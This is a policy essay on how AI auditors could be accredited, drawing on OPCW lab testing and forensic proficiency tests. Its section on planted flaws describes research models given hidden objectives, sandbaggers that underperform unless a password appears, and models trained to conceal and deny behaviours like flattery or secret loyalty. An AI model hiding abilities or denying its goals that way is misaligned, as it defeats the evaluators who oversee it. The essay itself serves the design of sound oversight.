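Certification, which Friedman preferred to licensing, excludes nobody and does not restrict methods. But a developer who wants a lenient audit can hire someone without a certificate. A legislature could address this by reserving only the signing of legally required audits for certified auditors, leaving research, journalism and voluntary testing open to anyone.

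Even a voluntary scheme can favour established firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a Singapore scheme to accredit AI testing firms, due to open in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation charges no fees, to keep the barrier low, but applicants need a relevant track record, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. New firms may struggle to build a track record if customers wait for them to be accredited before hiring them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* has the same problem, since it would limit a common fund to assessors with a record of attacking models to find weaknesses.

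Provisional accreditation is one way to keep the training without the monopoly. When Sensiba qualified to audit AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard, it got provisional status while the accreditor observed its first audit. Under this arrangement, a newcomer gets some of the supervision of an apprenticeship without first having to work for a competitor.

### Open examinations and separate tracks

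Anyone could sit an open examination, wherever they had learned the work, which matters because few organisations can train people on frontier models. A candidate might pass without the judgement that comes from working beside experienced evaluators, but time served is weak evidence of judgement too. American courts long accepted forensic examiners as experts because of their training and years of practice. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, write that people in high-stakes fields now widely accept that such credentials alone don't predict performance well enough.

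Separate tracks would let a virologist qualify to test for biological dangers without learning to audit a company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose that specialists work in consortia or as subcontractors, under a lead auditor who answers for the whole audit. This widens entry, but it makes the lead auditor's position valuable. If only large professional firms can fill it, specialists will depend on them for work. Narrow tracks also make boundary disputes more likely, like those between guilds in neighbouring trades, and in a very small speciality, every examiner may know the candidates.

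### How laboratories qualify by results

Chemical weapons inspectors already choose laboratories largely by their test results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends laboratories samples that contain chemicals known to the organisers, and each laboratory reports what it finds. Under OPCW rules, a laboratory fails the test if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

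The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for receiving real samples. A laboratory needs accreditation and either three As or two As and a B in its last three tests. It must normally take another test every year. If it fails, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and may withdraw its status. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended.

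Newcomers take the same test as established laboratories. In the second test of 2024, an undesignated Algerian police laboratory and Belgium's designated defence laboratory missed the same chemical, and both got a B. The OPCW (2025) published these results under the laboratories' names. The test also separates good work from bad. In a round reported by the OPCW (2022), ten laboratories found every chemical, while three failed for reporting chemicals that weren't there.

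Admission by test results removes the need for an incumbent's approval, but qualifying still takes money and time. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* mentions specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, and with two tests a year, a newcomer needs about a year to collect three results.

### Planted flaws in AI models

AI researchers have run similar exercises, usually called auditing games. In "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (Marks et al., 2025), teams with different levels of access investigated a language model that had been given a hidden objective. "Auditing Games for Sandbagging" (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added innocent models designed to attract false accusations, which the earlier game lacked.

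Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that didn't sandbag.

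The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have gotten by labeling every model a sandbagger.

If the game run by Taylor and colleagues had been an entrance examination, its blue team of specialists would have failed. The failure may reflect the methods available in 2025 more than the team's ability, but the game had only one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. An examiner would have to try each task on several teams first, because a flaw that nobody can find doesn't help distinguish good evaluators from bad ones.

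Examiners can vary the difficulty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58 per cent with a tool that generated many varied prompts.

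How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much. With the same tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing, the tool gave little advantage. Whoever prepares the models can therefore make the examination easy or nearly impossible without changing the syllabus. The AuditBench models are public, so they are good for practice, but an examiner would need new, secret ones.

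An examiner also needs to include clean systems in the exam. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra audited each one three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all the runs, 60 per cent of the checkable problems it reported failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, but about 15 per cent of the checkable problems were things the researchers couldn't find in the model.

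The prompt had named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. A candidate who knows what kinds to expect might pass with a similar script and then fail in a real audit. An examiner should keep the kinds secret and change them often. Candidates will also use AI agents, and banning the agents makes little sense when evaluators use them at work. The result then reflects the team and its tools together, which is roughly what a client is buying.

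### How many models a fair test needs

Five models are too few for a reliable test. The table assumes that half the models are flawed, a good team classifies each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, and each model takes 48 person-hours, the average in Taylor and colleagues' final game.

| Models | Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a good team passes | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
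| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% | 240 |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% | 480 |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 80% | 960 |

With 20 models, the test excludes nearly all guessers, but one good team in five still fails. It would take four people six weeks, which a large firm can spare more easily than a new one. Examiners could spread the models over several rounds and add up the scores. Requiring a pass in each of three separate rounds of five, as the OPCW does with its samples, would be much harsher, because a good team would pass all three only 40 per cent of the time.

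### What a pass shows

Scurich and Albright compare these tests to checking a measuring instrument. An instrument that fails can't be trusted, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field. A team that passes has shown that it can find certain kinds of planted flaw and avoid flagging a sound model. It hasn't shown that it would find a kind of danger nobody has thought to plant, or that it would report a flaw the client didn't want to hear about, which Gujarat's pollution auditors often failed to do.

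Firearms examiners show how a results test can go wrong. They compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, and on the main commercial test they usually get 1 per cent of answers or fewer wrong. The president of the company that sells it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In a 2023 test, none of the four bullets in question came from the gun under examination, but examiners wrongly reported a match about 19 per cent of the time, excluding one easy comparison. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

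About half the answers on the harder bullets were "inconclusive", and the company counted these as correct, partly because they were the most common answer. In AI evaluation, this scoring would reward agreement with the incumbents, even where they shared a blind spot. Testing with a planted flaw avoids this problem because the examiner knows the right answer. An examining body that depends on fees has a reason to make its test too easy, and one run by incumbents has a reason to make it too hard, so neither should set the pass mark alone.

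People also take more care when they know someone is testing them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments when a test sample arrives. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by mixing invented cases into the normal work of six of its sections, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

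An oversight body could do the same with AI audits if a developer agreed to plant a flaw in a copy of its model, or a false entry in its test logs. Auditors would then have a reason to be careful in every audit. The secret would be hard to keep, though, because auditors interview the developer's staff, and a developer that knew where the flaw was could tip off an auditor it liked.

### Expiry, outside boards and lapsing rules

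A credential that expires stops people from practising for decades because they once passed a test. Singapore's accreditation lasts 12 months. The conditions for renewal matter more than the interval. IAQG's *Ongoing Authentication* explains that aerospace auditors keep their credentials indefinitely if they complete a minimum number of audit days and training hours each year and pay a fee. An established auditor meets such a requirement by doing her normal job, while a newcomer with few clients, or someone back from a year's leave, may lose her credential without having become any worse at the work. Requiring auditors to find a fresh set of planted flaws would be fairer and would show whether the established auditor had kept up, though it would take everyone time each year.

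A board with a majority from outside the trade makes it harder for evaluators to restrict entry for their own benefit. Brundage and colleagues suggest an AI version of the American accounting oversight board, with government approval of its standards, and would let several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single government could capture it. But outsiders may not understand the work and could accept whatever their technical advisers tell them. Results tests reduce this problem, because a judge or an economist can read a table of flaws found and false alarms without knowing how to run the tests, though they would still need advice on whether the flaws were realistic. Staff and recent employees of AI developers shouldn't count as outsiders, since developers may prefer undemanding audits.

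Entry rules could also expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed them. Normally the people a rule keeps out have to campaign for its repeal, and they are poorer and more scattered than the insiders. If the rule expires by default, the insiders have to make their case again, using whatever evidence has accumulated about newcomers and missed flaws. They may well succeed, because they will be better organised than anyone else. Newcomers may also hesitate to spend a year qualifying for a credential that could soon be worthless. Expiry makes most sense for limits on who may practise. Duties to disclose conflicts of interest should stay in force, since ending them would help only people who want to hide their conflicts.

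### Freedom of method, with disclosure

If evaluators qualify by results, nobody has to prescribe how they work. *Challenges in Drug Surveillance* describes a test in which four services that check drugs for users received 20 unknown samples. The organisers set no fixed procedure because the services had different equipment. Brundage and colleagues want similar freedom for AI auditors, who would choose their own measures, criteria for success and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

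In return, auditors would have to record their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that details of how an auditor sets up a test can produce its conclusion without leaving any sign in the published numbers. When they checked their own tests of two models on five safety benchmarks, no result met all the conditions they had set for calling it confirmed. The case study is small, but it used the kind of evidence that regulators ask for.

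Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors register their questions and criteria before seeing the results, so that they can't adjust the criteria afterwards. This suits planned tests better than open investigations, in which auditors don't yet know what they are looking for. Publishing everything would let developers train their models to pass, so full details might go to an oversight body and a summary to the public. Disclosure also lets competitors copy a new firm's best idea, which hurts the firm but helps the trade, as when journeymen left and took their masters' secrets with them.

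### Who pays, and who gets the work

A new auditor who passes every test still needs clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign auditors to audits. One aim is to give new firms steady funding.

Having a clearinghouse assign auditors could do more for newcomers than any change to the examination, because developers would no longer choose the firm they already know. Random assignment among all accredited firms would get a new firm its first audit quickly, but if the clearinghouse favoured experience, established firms would keep getting the work. Minimum standards based on past audits would shut out new firms before assignment began. Because the fee is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad report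 can also stay out unless customers or insurers press it to join or the law requires it.

Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026. Until then, they would rely on other safeguards. For example, people who had recently left a developer could do narrow tasks as subcontractors but couldn't lead an audit. Auditing firms should also avoid getting much of their income from one client. The usual limit in other fields is 10 or 15 per cent, but they think AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. A strict limit would be hardest on a new firm, whose first client provides all its income.

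They assign the job of creating their accreditation programme to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", which in practice could mean the existing evaluators. They don't settle who would examine the first examiners, or whether existing firms would have to take the test.

### One design, two firms

Suppose a law restricts only who may sign compulsory audits, and any team may qualify by passing a written examination and then the 20-model test. Existing firms get no exemption. An accreditor observes each new firm's first audit, and every team is tested on five new models a year. A clearinghouse uses developers' fees to pay for the audits and assigns each audit at random to a qualified team. A board with a majority of outsiders runs the scheme, and the restriction lapses after five years.

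Under the alternative, a guild-style rule, newcomers must work for two years at an accredited firm, existing firms qualify automatically, and developers choose their auditors. In this invented example, the newcomer is a team of four researchers, and the established firm has four such teams. There are 20 audits a year at $200,000 each. An evaluator's time costs $100 an hour, and a trainee earns $50,000 a year less than she could elsewhere. Developers give the established firm 14 of the 20 audits under the guild-style rule. Under the open design, ten teams qualify and each gets two audits on average.

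| | Newcomer, guild-style rule | Newcomer, open design | Established firm, guild-style rule | Established firm, open design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed to qualify | Two years as trainees | Six weeks of testing | None | Six weeks for each team |
| Cost of qualifying | $400,000 in lost pay | $96,000 | $0 | $384,000 |
| Yearly audit income once qualified | Whatever developers offer | $400,000 | $2.8 million | $1.6 million |

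The newcomer gains a great deal if it can pay $96,000 for the test and isn't among the one in five good teams that fail by bad luck. The common fund could pay for the test once a team had passed the written examination. If ten new teams took the test each year, the fund would spend $960,000 a year, nearly a quarter of what developers spend on audits. That is a lot, but without this funding the design would mainly help newcomers who already had money.

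Exempting the established firm from the test would save it $384,000 and hide whether its teams were any good. The saving is far larger than most discounts for incumbents. For example, IEEE, an engineering association, charges new lead assessors in its AI ethics programme $999 a year and gave existing ones their first year free, a difference too small to keep many firms out.

The established firm loses $1.2 million a year in audit income and might try to recover it by entering more teams, so the clearinghouse would need to cap each firm's share. Random assignment also gives a team that barely passed as much work as the best one, which the clearinghouse could correct by assigning more audits to teams with better scores. An established firm would then win back some of its lost work if it was better, but not for having arrived first.
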